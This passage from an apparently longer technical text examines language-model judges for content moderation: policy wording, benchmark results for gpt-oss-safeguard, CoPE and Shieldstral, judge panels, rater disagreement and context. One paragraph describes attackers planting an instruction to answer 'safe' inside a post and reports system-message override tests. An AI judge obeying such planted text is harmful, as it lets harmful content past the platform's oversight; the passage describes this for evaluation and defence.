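A small set of labeled texts gives only a rough estimate of how well the policy works. If it contains 50 harmful texts and the judge catches 45, recall is 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96. An author who keeps editing the policy until the judge labels every text correctly has fitted it to those texts, so the final test needs texts that weren't used in the editing.

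Chakrabarti and colleagues devised a way to find unclear wording in a policy with much less human labelling. They wrote a policy, had a language model rephrase it without changing the meaning, and labelled the same texts under both versions with SafetyKit, a moderation tool that used GPT-4. People reviewed only the texts that got different labels. The team then revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

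The researchers describe a clear policy as one on which human readers agree with each other at an F1 of at least 0.9, but their stopping rule measures how consistently one AI tool reads two wordings. The rule catches wording that the tool reads inconsistently, but if the tool misreads both versions in the same way, nobody reviews the text. The researchers avoided rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. Willner concedes that a standard such as "this feels creepy" may not work with a machine.

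### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as two downloadable models, 120b and 20b, named for their approximate size in billions of parameters. They are a public version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained to label texts under a policy by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. This approach also needs expert labels, but they teach the model to apply policies in general, so OpenAI can change a policy without collecting new labels.

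OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the first, the model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it labelled the text correctly under every policy. The second used the public moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, and the third used ToxicChat, a collection of user queries to an open-source chatbot.

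| Model | All policies correct | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The figures in the first column are low partly because a judge must get every policy right on a text. A judge that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right on only 48% of texts. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers cannot convert these results into accuracy on a single policy. The extra training did help, since the 120b model scored almost 14 points higher than the general model it came from.

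The public tests show smaller differences, and the 20b model did at least as well as the 120b model on both. On the 2022 set, OpenAI used its internal policies, adapting one because the rules had changed since the set was labelled. The best F1, 82.9%, is close to the 81.3% that Qwen3Guard reached on the same set in loose mode. Reading the policy therefore gave little advantage over a guard model on these familiar categories, and the case for a judge is stronger for rules that no classifier has learned.

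The computing power required is a serious limit. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of OpenAI's total. For self-harm, OpenAI reduces the work by running small classifiers before Safety Reasoner, but each stage misses some texts. If the classifiers pass on 95% of the self-harm texts and the reasoner recognises 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%. OpenAI sometimes runs the reasoner in the background so that users do not have to wait, and intervenes if it finds something unsafe.

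A judge also reads text by people who may want to fool it, for example by putting an instruction to answer "safe" in a post. OpenAI tested a similar weakness by using its models as chatbots and checking whether a user's message could override the system message. The 20b safeguard model resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the general model it came from. These rates may differ in moderation, which the test didn't cover.

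### Smaller and newer models

CoPE, a model with 9 billion parameters, gives its verdict as a single 0 or 1, whereas reasoning models may write hundreds of tokens first. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on examples in which the same text could violate one policy and be acceptable under another, so that it would have to read the policy instead of relying on a fixed idea of what is harmful. For each of seven topics, including self-harm and sexual content, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser ones. For some topics they then made smaller changes, such as removing one protected group, which gave roughly 15 to 25 versions.

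In the original tests, CoPE matched GPT-4o on self-harm with an F1 of 88%, and beat it on sexual content by 89% to 82%. Zentropi published a larger comparison with its second model in May 2026, using texts and policies that the model had not seen in training. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Model | Self-harm | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B (second model) | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
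| CoPE-A (first model) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Zentropi wrote the policies and produced the labels with help from language models, which gave its own models an advantage. The differences between categories are still informative. The first five models perform almost equally well on self-harm but differ widely on violence, where Claude Opus 4.6 caught 87% of the violations but only 36% of its flags were correct.

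Zentropi's second model did much worse than its first on sexual content. The company advises customers to write a policy that fits their labelled data. This is still easier than retraining, but a policy can suit one model better than another, so customers may have to revise their policies after an upgrade even if their rules have not changed.

In August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The operator asks it one yes/no question about a text, such as whether the text promotes violence. Calvi and colleagues trained it on about 54 million examples. Many of these paired a harmful text with a question about a different harm, so the correct answer was "no", but a model that had only learned to spot harmful text in general would wrongly answer "yes".

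Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3% on a test with categories that differed from those in training, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. That is a good result for a model that is about a seventh of the size and does no reasoning. But language models wrote the test texts to illustrate the differences between categories, and real posts are rarely so clear-cut. Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, adds that Shieldstral does better with detailed policies than with terse ones, and that an operator with several policies has to ask it a separate question for each.

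*AdaGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, which take actions as well as writing text. The policies in its training data have 1 to 100 rules. Some examples change only a permission or an exception in the policy, and others change only the agent's behaviour.

According to Ponak, the vast majority of openly downloadable safety models that ROOST added to its collection or developers released in 2026 can read a supplied policy. Ponak also cautions that a model may score well merely because its built-in judgement matches the rules in the test. ROOST also hosts collections of policies for platforms without a safety team. These include the prompts from OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which cover risks including graphic violence and graphic sexual content. OpenAI acknowledges there that even experienced teams often struggle to turn a general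 safety goal into precise rules.

### Judges that grade AI systems

Developers also use language model judges to test chatbots. OpenAI uses grading models to check a chatbot's answers against the relevant policy, and reports the share that were not unsafe as *not_unsafe*. In its October 2025 tests of difficult conversations about self-harm intent, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.950. The safeguard version scored 0.864 when used as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI kept *not_unsafe* as the main measure for difficult conversations.

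The measure does not capture how good an answer is, so a curt, useless reply to a suicidal user could pass. The grader's mistakes also affect the result. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, and that the grader misses a fifth of those and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. It flags 5.9% of all answers, so the chatbot scores 0.941 instead of 0.950. If an equally safe chatbot has a style that raises the grader's false-alarm rate to 4%, it scores 0.922 and looks less safe than the first.

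A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria to give a more detailed grade. For an answer to someone who discloses self-harm, the judge might check whether the answer gives details of a method, responds to the person's distress and suggests a source of help. Each criterion can be graded yes/no or on a scale, and the developer decides how to combine the results.

Developers can also combine several judges. *JuryProbe* (2026) credits Verga and colleagues (2024) with promoting panels of smaller, varied models as an alternative to one expensive judge. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 98% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

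Language models seem to be closer to the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. A standard formula for the number of effective votes among n equally correlated judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. By that formula, a correlation of only about 0.39 reduces nine judges to 2.2 effective votes.

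*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reached a similar result on seven sets of items graded on ordered scales. The median grade from a jury was not clearly better than the best single judge's grade on any set. The study also examined 83 confident errors by Jev, a model that returns choices or probabilities without writing text. In 82 of them, the median answer from three language models was wrong in the same way.

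So a unanimous "safe" from a panel is weaker evidence than it seems. *JuryProbe*, which deals with factual claims, sends high-risk approvals to a separate check against evidence instead of adding more judges. For sensitive content, that check might be a human reviewer. A developer with a small budget would probably do better with the best single judge for its own policy than with a panel of nine.

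### Policy text or past decisions

Human moderators learn a policy partly from how colleagues decided earlier cases, and a language model judge could do the same. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared judging from earlier decisions with judging from a written policy. They liken the two approaches to legal systems based on precedents and on codes. Their test, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. They labelled every post themselves under Bluesky's categories.

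In one condition, the models received a policy of up to 3,000 words that defined the labels, explained the reasons for the rules, and gave detailed criteria and exceptions. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the researchers used rules from Hive, whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels. In the other condition, the models received definitions of the labels, ten past decisions for each label, and ten safe posts.

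On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best set of precedents. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and 0.42, and the open-weight model Gemma 4 scored 0.52 and 0.47. Bluesky's own moderation scored 0.22. Only about 27 of these posts broke the rules, so missing one more lowers recall by almost four percentage points. Gemini's near tie is more convincing on another 1,000 posts, chosen because they resembled ones Bluesky had moderated. The researchers judged about 350 of those to be violations, and Gemini scored 0.83 with the policy and 0.84 with precedents.

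Using precedents made the models much slower or more expensive to run, largely because the examples included images. Gemma took more than six times as long, and Gemini and GPT-5.6 cost roughly three times as much. Detailed policy rules added much less time and expense. With only the short definitions, the models flagged far too much, and adding the detailed rules roughly halved their flagging rates.

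The comparison was somewhat biased against using precedents. The precedents were Bluesky's own decisions, and the researchers considered 16% of the moderated posts in their sample harmless, so a model that copied Bluesky faithfully would lose points. The prompt also contained many more violations than safe posts, which may have made the models more likely to flag posts.

The guard models did badly. On the random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while Llama 4 Scout, the general model it is based on, scored 0.44. Shieldstral scored only 0.13 with Bluesky's policy because it flagged 34% of the posts. Mistral trained it to answer one narrow question at a time, so a whole platform policy was probably a poor fit. Still, an operator who pasted in an existing policy would have gotten poor results.

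*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) tested whether past cases help a model that already has the rules. It used two similar models, Jev and Laya. Each had to name the broken rule or answer that there was none, first with the full list of rules and then with the same list plus the five most similar past cases.

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
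|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Reddit test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

The precedents helped Jev every time. With only the rules, Jev scored slightly below 50% on the Reddit test set, where always answering "no rule broken" would have scored 50% because half the comments broke no rule. This is a problem for the simplest version of the view, that an evaluator needs only a clear text. Laya gained much less from the precedents and did slightly worse in the six large communities, so the benefit depends on the model.

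Mazzoni and Failla also used ModerationBench, but without a written policy and with captions in place of images. Adding five similar cases raised Jev's F1 from 73% to 79%. Majumdar and colleagues had found that choosing the most similar posts gave worse results than choosing typical ones. The results probably differ in part because Mazzoni and Failla took their cases from the benchmark itself, so the closest cases could include safe posts, and the same people labeled the cases and produced the gold labels.

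When a policy is settled, it makes sense to give the judge both the rules and some well-checked decisions, and OpenAI's template has room for a few examples. Past decisions are less useful just after a policy changes, which is when a judge is supposed to have its biggest advantage. A forum that has just rewritten its self-harm rule has no decisions under the new wording, and some of its old ones are now wrong, so someone has to review them before the judge can use them.

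## The case for keeping disagreement among raters

Developers test trained classifiers and language model judges against gold labels. Often, several people read each text, and the answer most of them give becomes its gold label. Some researchers object that this loses information. People disagree about what is offensive, sexual or dangerous partly because they have different values and experiences, and a single label does not record whose judgement it reflects. These researchers want developers to keep every rater's answer and build evaluators that report how opinion divides. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on this approach, which its supporters call *perspectivism*.

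Ignoring raters who disagree with the majority can make an evaluator look much better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity classifier whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once researchers properly accounted for those raters. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5.

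### Why raters disagree

Suppose ten people rate the forum post "Nobody understands me like my razor does lol", and six call it harmful. The other four may have called it harmless for different reasons. One clicked the wrong button. Another had no instructions on whether jokes about self-harm count as harmful. A third thought the writer was talking about shaving, a mistake that reading the rest of the thread would have corrected. The fourth understood the joke, the rules and the context, and believes that dark humour helps people cope.

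Only the last of these is a difference in values. A developer can deal with the others by checking for slips, rewriting the policy and showing raters more of the conversation. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that researchers should fix mistakes and unclear guidelines, but should record and analyse disagreement rooted in beliefs and experience.

It is hard to tell how much disagreement comes from differences in opinion and how much from error. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2023 study by Sandri and colleagues, who sorted disagreements about offensive language into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the most common. But Xu and Jurgens also cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so a single answer can be weak evidence of what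 a rater believes.

For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, raters reviewed their own disagreements. They had first given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and set aside answers that differed but were equally right, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that raters read a comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid. A developer who kept all the original disagreement would have mistaken many slips and compatible answers for differences of opinion.

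### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labelling. In *descriptive* labelling, raters report their own beliefs, as in a survey, so disagreement among them is a finding. In *prescriptive* labelling, raters apply one belief, which the dataset's creators set out in written guidelines, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. OpenAI's process for its 2022 classifier was prescriptive, with detailed instructions and regular sessions on ambiguous cases.

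The researchers complain that the labels in most datasets neither capture a clear range of beliefs nor apply a consistent rule, because the datasets' creators give raters some instructions but leave a lot to personal judgement.

To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidelines | Average agreement | Kappa |
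|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | detailed | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition was no better than asking for opinions, and the posts that divided raters did not differ systematically between the first two groups. Raters given little instruction seem to fall back on their own views. Low agreement in a published dataset is therefore hard to interpret, because detailed guidelines might have removed most of the disagreement.

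### Evidence that raters' attitudes matter

The best-known evidence that disagreement follows people's beliefs comes from Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and to answer questions about their attitudes. Five posts were anti-Black, five used African American English and five were vulgar.

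Ratings of the anti-Black posts were most strongly linked to raters' racist beliefs. Raters who scored higher on a scale of such beliefs found the posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57), and these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in racism ratings between people. Raters who thought that hate speech does harm tended to rate the same posts as more racist (0.53). Raters' race mattered less. On average, Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

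Fifteen posts is very few, so the researchers ran a second study in which 173 raters scored 571 posts, with six raters per post. The links between attitudes and ratings of anti-Black posts were in the same direction as in the first study. Perspective API's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs.

This supports the complaint that a single score can favour one group's judgement even though nobody chose that group. But it also shows why a developer might not want to preserve every opinion, since few platforms would want their evaluator to give weight to a rater who finds anti-Black posts harmless because of racist beliefs.

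Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings per item than the three to five in most datasets. The items were conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For one set of 350 conversations, the team recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for a balance of age and ethnic groups, and every rater judged every conversation. They answered 16 questions on harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and one "yes" made the conversation unsafe. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A second set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

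In the smaller set, about 60% of the individual ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Trust and safety experts also labelled each conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A developer who used the crowd's majority as the gold label would therefore apply a much more permissive standard than the experts did.

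The experts write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations for a living, so they may have noticed violations that the crowd missed, which could explain the gap without any difference in values. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design. They also found that some demographic characteristics influenced ratings more than others.

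Both projects are mostly about offence and general chatbot safety, and there is less evidence on sexual content and violence. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey in which people from eight countries differed strongly on how harmful sexually explicit language is, while people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. If that pattern holds generally, recording disagreement is more useful for sexual content than for open calls to kill.

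### Four ways to use ten answers

The ten ratings of the razor post, six "harmful" and four "harmless", can train an evaluator in several ways.

Majority vote makes the gold label "harmful", just as if all ten raters had agreed. Developers usually train classifiers by minimising *cross-entropy*, a penalty for giving the gold label a low probability. If the model gives "harmful" a probability p, the penalty is −ln p. This falls from 0.51 at p = 0.6 to 0.11 at p = 0.9, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a post that raters disagreed about.

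The vote is also unstable when there are few raters. If 60% of all potential raters would call the razor post harmful, three raters chosen at random will produce a "harmless" majority 35% of the time. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes how two posts containing the same offensive phrase can receive opposite majority labels when different people rate them. The model is then trained on contradictory labels, even though each rater may have been consistent.

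A *soft label* keeps the proportions. The target for the razor post is 0.6 for "harmful" and 0.4 for "harmless", and the penalty becomes:

L = −[0.6 × log p + 0.4 × log(1 − p)]

If 60% of raters call a post harmful, the cross-entropy loss is 0.98 at p = 0.9 and reaches its minimum, 0.67, at p = 0.6. The model therefore learns to answer 0.6. This is its estimate of the share of people who would call the post harmful. It looks like an ordinary confidence score, but the model could be very sure that the share is 0.6.

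Ten raters give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would apply a label. If six of the ten apply it, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%, so most people might not apply it. With 104 raters and the same split, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%. Gordon and colleagues raise a separate problem, that soft labels show how many people disagree but not who they are.

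Davani and colleagues predict each rater's answer separately. A shared language model processes the text, and each rater has a small output layer. Most raters label only part of the data, so the training penalty for a text adds up the errors only for the raters who labelled it. For the razor post, a perfect model would predict six answers of "harmful" and four of "harmless". The developer can take the majority, report the share of "harmful" answers, or calculate the variance, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance ranges from 0 for unanimous answers to 0.25 for an even split.

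The researchers trained a model to predict each rater's answer and tested it on posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had labelled the 27,665 posts for hate speech, with about three raters per post. The researchers compared the majority of the 18 predicted answers with the real majority vote and got an F1 of 59.5%, against 57.3% for a model trained on majority labels. Precision was higher (59.0% against 49.5%) but recall was lower (60.0% against 68.8%), so a platform that mainly wants to avoid missing hate speech might prefer the model trained on majority labels. On six tasks about emotions in Reddit posts, the two methods did about equally well.

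The variance may be more useful than the small gain in F1. It averaged 0.049 when the new model was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a platform could send high-variance posts to a moderator. One Gab post declared that traitors deserve to be shot. A third of its raters had labeled it hate speech, as did seven of the 18 outputs, so an operator could see that the post is contentious. The model trained on majority labels classified it as hateful without showing any disagreement.

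A separate output layer for each rater works for 18 raters but not for thousands who each label a few texts. Newer systems represent each rater by a list of numbers learned from that rater's labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and models the groups.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning also requires deciding whose answers count. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. Their model uses the text of a new comment, a rater's identity, and characteristics such as the rater's gender, race and political affiliation to predict how that person would rate the comment.

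The operator then specifies the characteristics of the members of a jury, which usually has 12 seats. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen raters who have those characteristics and predicts each rater's answer. It combines the predictions by averaging ratings or, for yes/no questions, by majority vote. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same composition and reports the median result, so that a few badly predicted jurors do not decide the outcome.

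Suppose four of the ten people who rated the razor post have personal experience of self-harm. All four called it harmful, as did two of the other six. If the model predicts the same shares for similar people, a jury with six members from each group gives an average of 6 + 6 × 1/3 = 8 of 12 votes for "harmful", a clear majority. A jury with two members who have experience of self-harm and ten who do not gives an average of 2 + 10 × 1/3, or about 5.3 votes, so the post counts as harmless.

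The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In this example, the second jury would need four members with experience of self-harm, because three would produce a 6–6 tie on average. An operator who sees that changing two seats would reverse the verdict knows that it depends heavily on who is asked.

On new comments, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.81 for a version given only the raters' groups and 0.90 for an ordinary model that predicts the same rating for everyone. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from information about individual raters, which makes a jury chosen by race or gender a crude way to represent opinions. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) also found that giving a language model the rater's identity as well as their demographic attributes brought its predictions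 closest to the real spread of ratings on texts that raters disagreed about.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The share of non-white members in the 16 juries they analysed was 2.9 times that in the original data, and these juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's verdicts. Reversals were more common on comments that had divided raters. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better, since there was no agreed standard to compare them with.

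The researchers discuss several risks of the method. An operator can pack a jury with people who share a prejudice, by accident or on purpose. A platform can blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. The researchers want operators to publish the composition of their juries so that users can challenge it. But the data about raters is sensitive. To build the jury for the razor post, a company would need to store which raters had harmed themselves.

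### Whether models can predict the split

All these methods except majority vote depend on predicting human disagreement, and recent tests suggest that this is difficult. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted either the distribution of ratings or each rater's answer. The 2023 competition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. The 2025 data covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one statement follows from another, so the 2025 competition did not test the methods on harmful content.

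The organisers stopped using cross-entropy to grade predictions because it can behave counterintuitively. For example, a perfect prediction would get a penalty of 0.67 for the razor post but 0 for a unanimous post. For the irony data they used the *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. A perfect prediction always gets 0 on this measure, and predicting an even split for the razor post would get 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

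The winning team did modestly better than simple baselines. Its average distance on irony was 0.42, which means its estimate of the share of raters who called a text ironic was off by about 21 percentage points. Always predicting the most common distribution would have been off by about 26. When it predicted individual answers, the team was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. The team found that examples of a rater's earlier answers helped a lot and that demographic information hardly helped. All the raters in the test had also appeared in the training data, whereas most users of a platform have never labelled anything for it.

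Language models can also estimate how raters will split from the text and the guidelines alone. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models of several sizes what proportion of annotators would give a post a particular label. On 1,000 random Gab posts, the best language model's predicted variance correlated at 0.46 with the real variance. A much smaller model trained on human ratings reached 0.55.

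Researchers tested models on 200 Gab posts, chosen because at least a third of the raters disagreed with the majority. The best language model's estimates of how raters split were off by 17 percentage points, and the small trained models' by about 25. Always answering 50% would have been off by no more than 17 points, so even the best model did no better than a constant guess.

Models trained to reason towards a single checkable answer did worse than ordinary chat models on posts that raters disagreed about, winning only 18% of the comparisons. In a sample of the reasoning, the researchers usually found an assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. This assumption is useful for enforcing a policy but makes a model worse at predicting public opinion. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

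More recent work points to the same weakness. Ruiz and Agustoslu (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used social media content to test models that read both text and images. The larger models tended to do best where people agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where people disagreed. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, could predict the amount of disagreement about offensive and hateful language moderately well. Their models had more trouble with texts that divided raters into opposing camps, where an operator would most want a warning, and often underestimated how opposed the raters were.

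A panel of language models is not a substitute for varied human raters. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, the models agreed with each other more than the human annotators did. If people split 6–4 on whether a post is harmful and nine models all call it harmful, the models' labels won't show that people disagreed.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replace one human answer per item with a model's answer and check whether agreement among the raters falls by more than a small margin. They warn that a model can pass this test and still disagree with a smaller group of raters. If the model is supposed to match every group, they suggest running the test separately within each one.

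### Why a platform may still want one answer

A moderator has to leave the razor post up or take it down, and a score of 0.6 does not settle which. Critics of perspectivism can add that trained raters agree well when they have a clear policy. Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines raised kappa to 0.78. Majumdar and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.81 between two of the researchers behind ModerationBench, who separately labelled its posts under Bluesky's categories. A third researcher settled the remaining disagreements. If good instructions remove most disagreement, developers might do better to improve their instructions than to model the disagreement that poor instructions cause.

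Perspectivists can reply that this agreement shows only that people can follow the same rule. Whoever writes the guidelines still has to choose which belief to put in them. If the forum's policy counts jokes about self-harm as harmful, all ten raters may label the razor post harmful, even though the four who thought it harmless have not changed their minds.

Raters also use their own judgement where guidelines leave gaps, and training does not remove every difference between them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, cites a study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, although both groups had received training.

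The reply is correct but less damaging than it sounds. As Röttger and colleagues point out, people can read and dispute written guidelines. Nobody can do that with the unstated values of three anonymous raters. For enforcement, a platform is better off with prescriptive labels, provided it publishes the rule.

Descriptive ratings are more useful earlier, when the platform is deciding what the rule should be. The forum could ask its members, including those who have harmed themselves, about posts like the one about the razor, and see who would object to banning them and who would object to allowing them. It would not need a survey to decide whether a post explains a method of self-harm, because a trained reader who recognises the method is right even if the other nine raters miss it.

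## The case that words alone do not decide the category

One of the ten people who rated the razor post misread it because they had not seen the rest of the thread. Many evaluators also score posts without seeing the thread. Civil-society groups and researchers who study *counterspeech*, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false posts, argue that the same sentence can warn, report, joke, confess or incite, depending on who says it and to whom. Suicide-prevention specialists share this concern because they advise people to ask a friend directly about suicide, so their leaflets contain the words a filter looks for.

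The digital rights group EFF argued in July 2026 that wrongful removals are a predictable result of leaving judgements about culture, context and identity to automated systems. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* describes filters that remove documentation of human rights abuses because they cannot distinguish a report of violence from harmful content. Those filters match keywords or known files, so they are much cruder than a language model judge. People who hold this view think better models will help, but only to a limited extent.

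### Four questions about a text

Asking whether a text is "self-harm content" runs together four questions: what the text is about, what stance the writer takes, what the writer is doing (asking, telling, urging, threatening), and what effect the text is likely to have. Here are plausible answers for the five example texts from the first section:

| Text | Topic | Stance | Act | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
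| Disclosure | self-harm | distressed | confiding, perhaps asking for help | may bring help, if someone answers |
| News report | suicide | neutral | reporting | informs most readers |
| Scene in a novel | self-harm | unstated | telling a story | moves most readers, may upset some |
| Prevention advice | suicide | opposed | advising | may lead a reader to help a friend |
| Encouragement | self-harm | in favour | urging | may lead to an injury |

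A topic detector identifies only that a text is about self-harm, so it gives all five texts the same label. Stance separates the encouragement from the prevention advice, but not the disclosure from the news report, because neither of those two texts recommends self-harm or argues against it. An operator who wants to find users in danger needs to know what the writer is doing, such as disclosing self-harm or reporting on it.

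The likely effect is the hardest to judge from the text because it depends on the reader. The scene from the novel might be harmless to most people but upset someone who stopped cutting last month. Even the act can change with the setting. "I've started hurting myself again and I haven't told anyone" is a confession in a message to a friend, a line in a school play, and an exercise in a handout for crisis-line volunteers.

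Suppliers define their categories by different criteria. Microsoft defines self-harm content only by topic, while a text can meet OpenAI's definition through the stance it takes, the act it performs or its topic alone.

### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish *using* words from *mentioning* them. In content moderation, this is the difference between saying something oneself and quoting, reporting or discussing it. Someone who writes "Stop talking and do it" to a person in distress uses the words, while someone who writes "A boy in my class told her to stop talking and do it, and I reported him" mentions them.

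Counterspeech depends on mention, since it is difficult to rebut a claim without repeating it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studies pairs of posts in which the first makes a hateful or false statement and the second answers it. One reply traces the claim that Jews are born greedy to medieval stereotypes, and has to state the claim to do so. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by the reply and the original post averaged 3.44 words.

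The overlap is short, and the rest of the reply usually makes its purpose clear. A careful reader could classify most of these replies from the text alone, so an evaluator that gets them wrong has misread the text. The language models the researchers tested often mistook mention for use. The researchers note that the distinction is hard to study in online counterspeech because people often leave out the quotation marks that would signal a mention. Mentions are also rarer than uses, so it is easy to overlook how well a system handles them.

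When such an evaluator removes counterspeech, it removes a rebuttal to the false claim and may silence a member of the group under attack. Facebook has published advice on how to write counterspeech so that its systems do not mistake it for hate speech. This leaves the people who answer abuse to work around the software's mistakes.

The distinction between use and mention does not settle all four questions. A person can quote "stop talking and do it" with approval, which makes the quotation part of the encouragement. The disclosure uses its words sincerely but should not be punished. Gligorić and colleagues also separate mention from whether a speaker is committed to a statement's truth. Harmful language often takes the form of a question or a hint, which commits the speaker to very little.

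### The limit on scoring the wording alone

Sometimes a text does not contain enough information to determine its category. Suppose members of a forum post the reply "Stop talking about it and do it" 100 times. In 70 cases they are answering someone who keeps putting off a doctor's appointment, and in 30 someone who has described wanting to hurt themselves. An evaluator that sees only the reply gets the same input every time. It is right 70 times if it always passes the reply and 30 times if it always flags it.

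It cannot do better by flagging some of them. Let p be the share of contexts in which the wording is harmful, and q the share of its appearances that the evaluator flags. Since the evaluator cannot tell the contexts apart, it flags the same share of the harmful and the harmless ones, on average. It is right when it flags a harmful case or passes a harmless one:

accuracy = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

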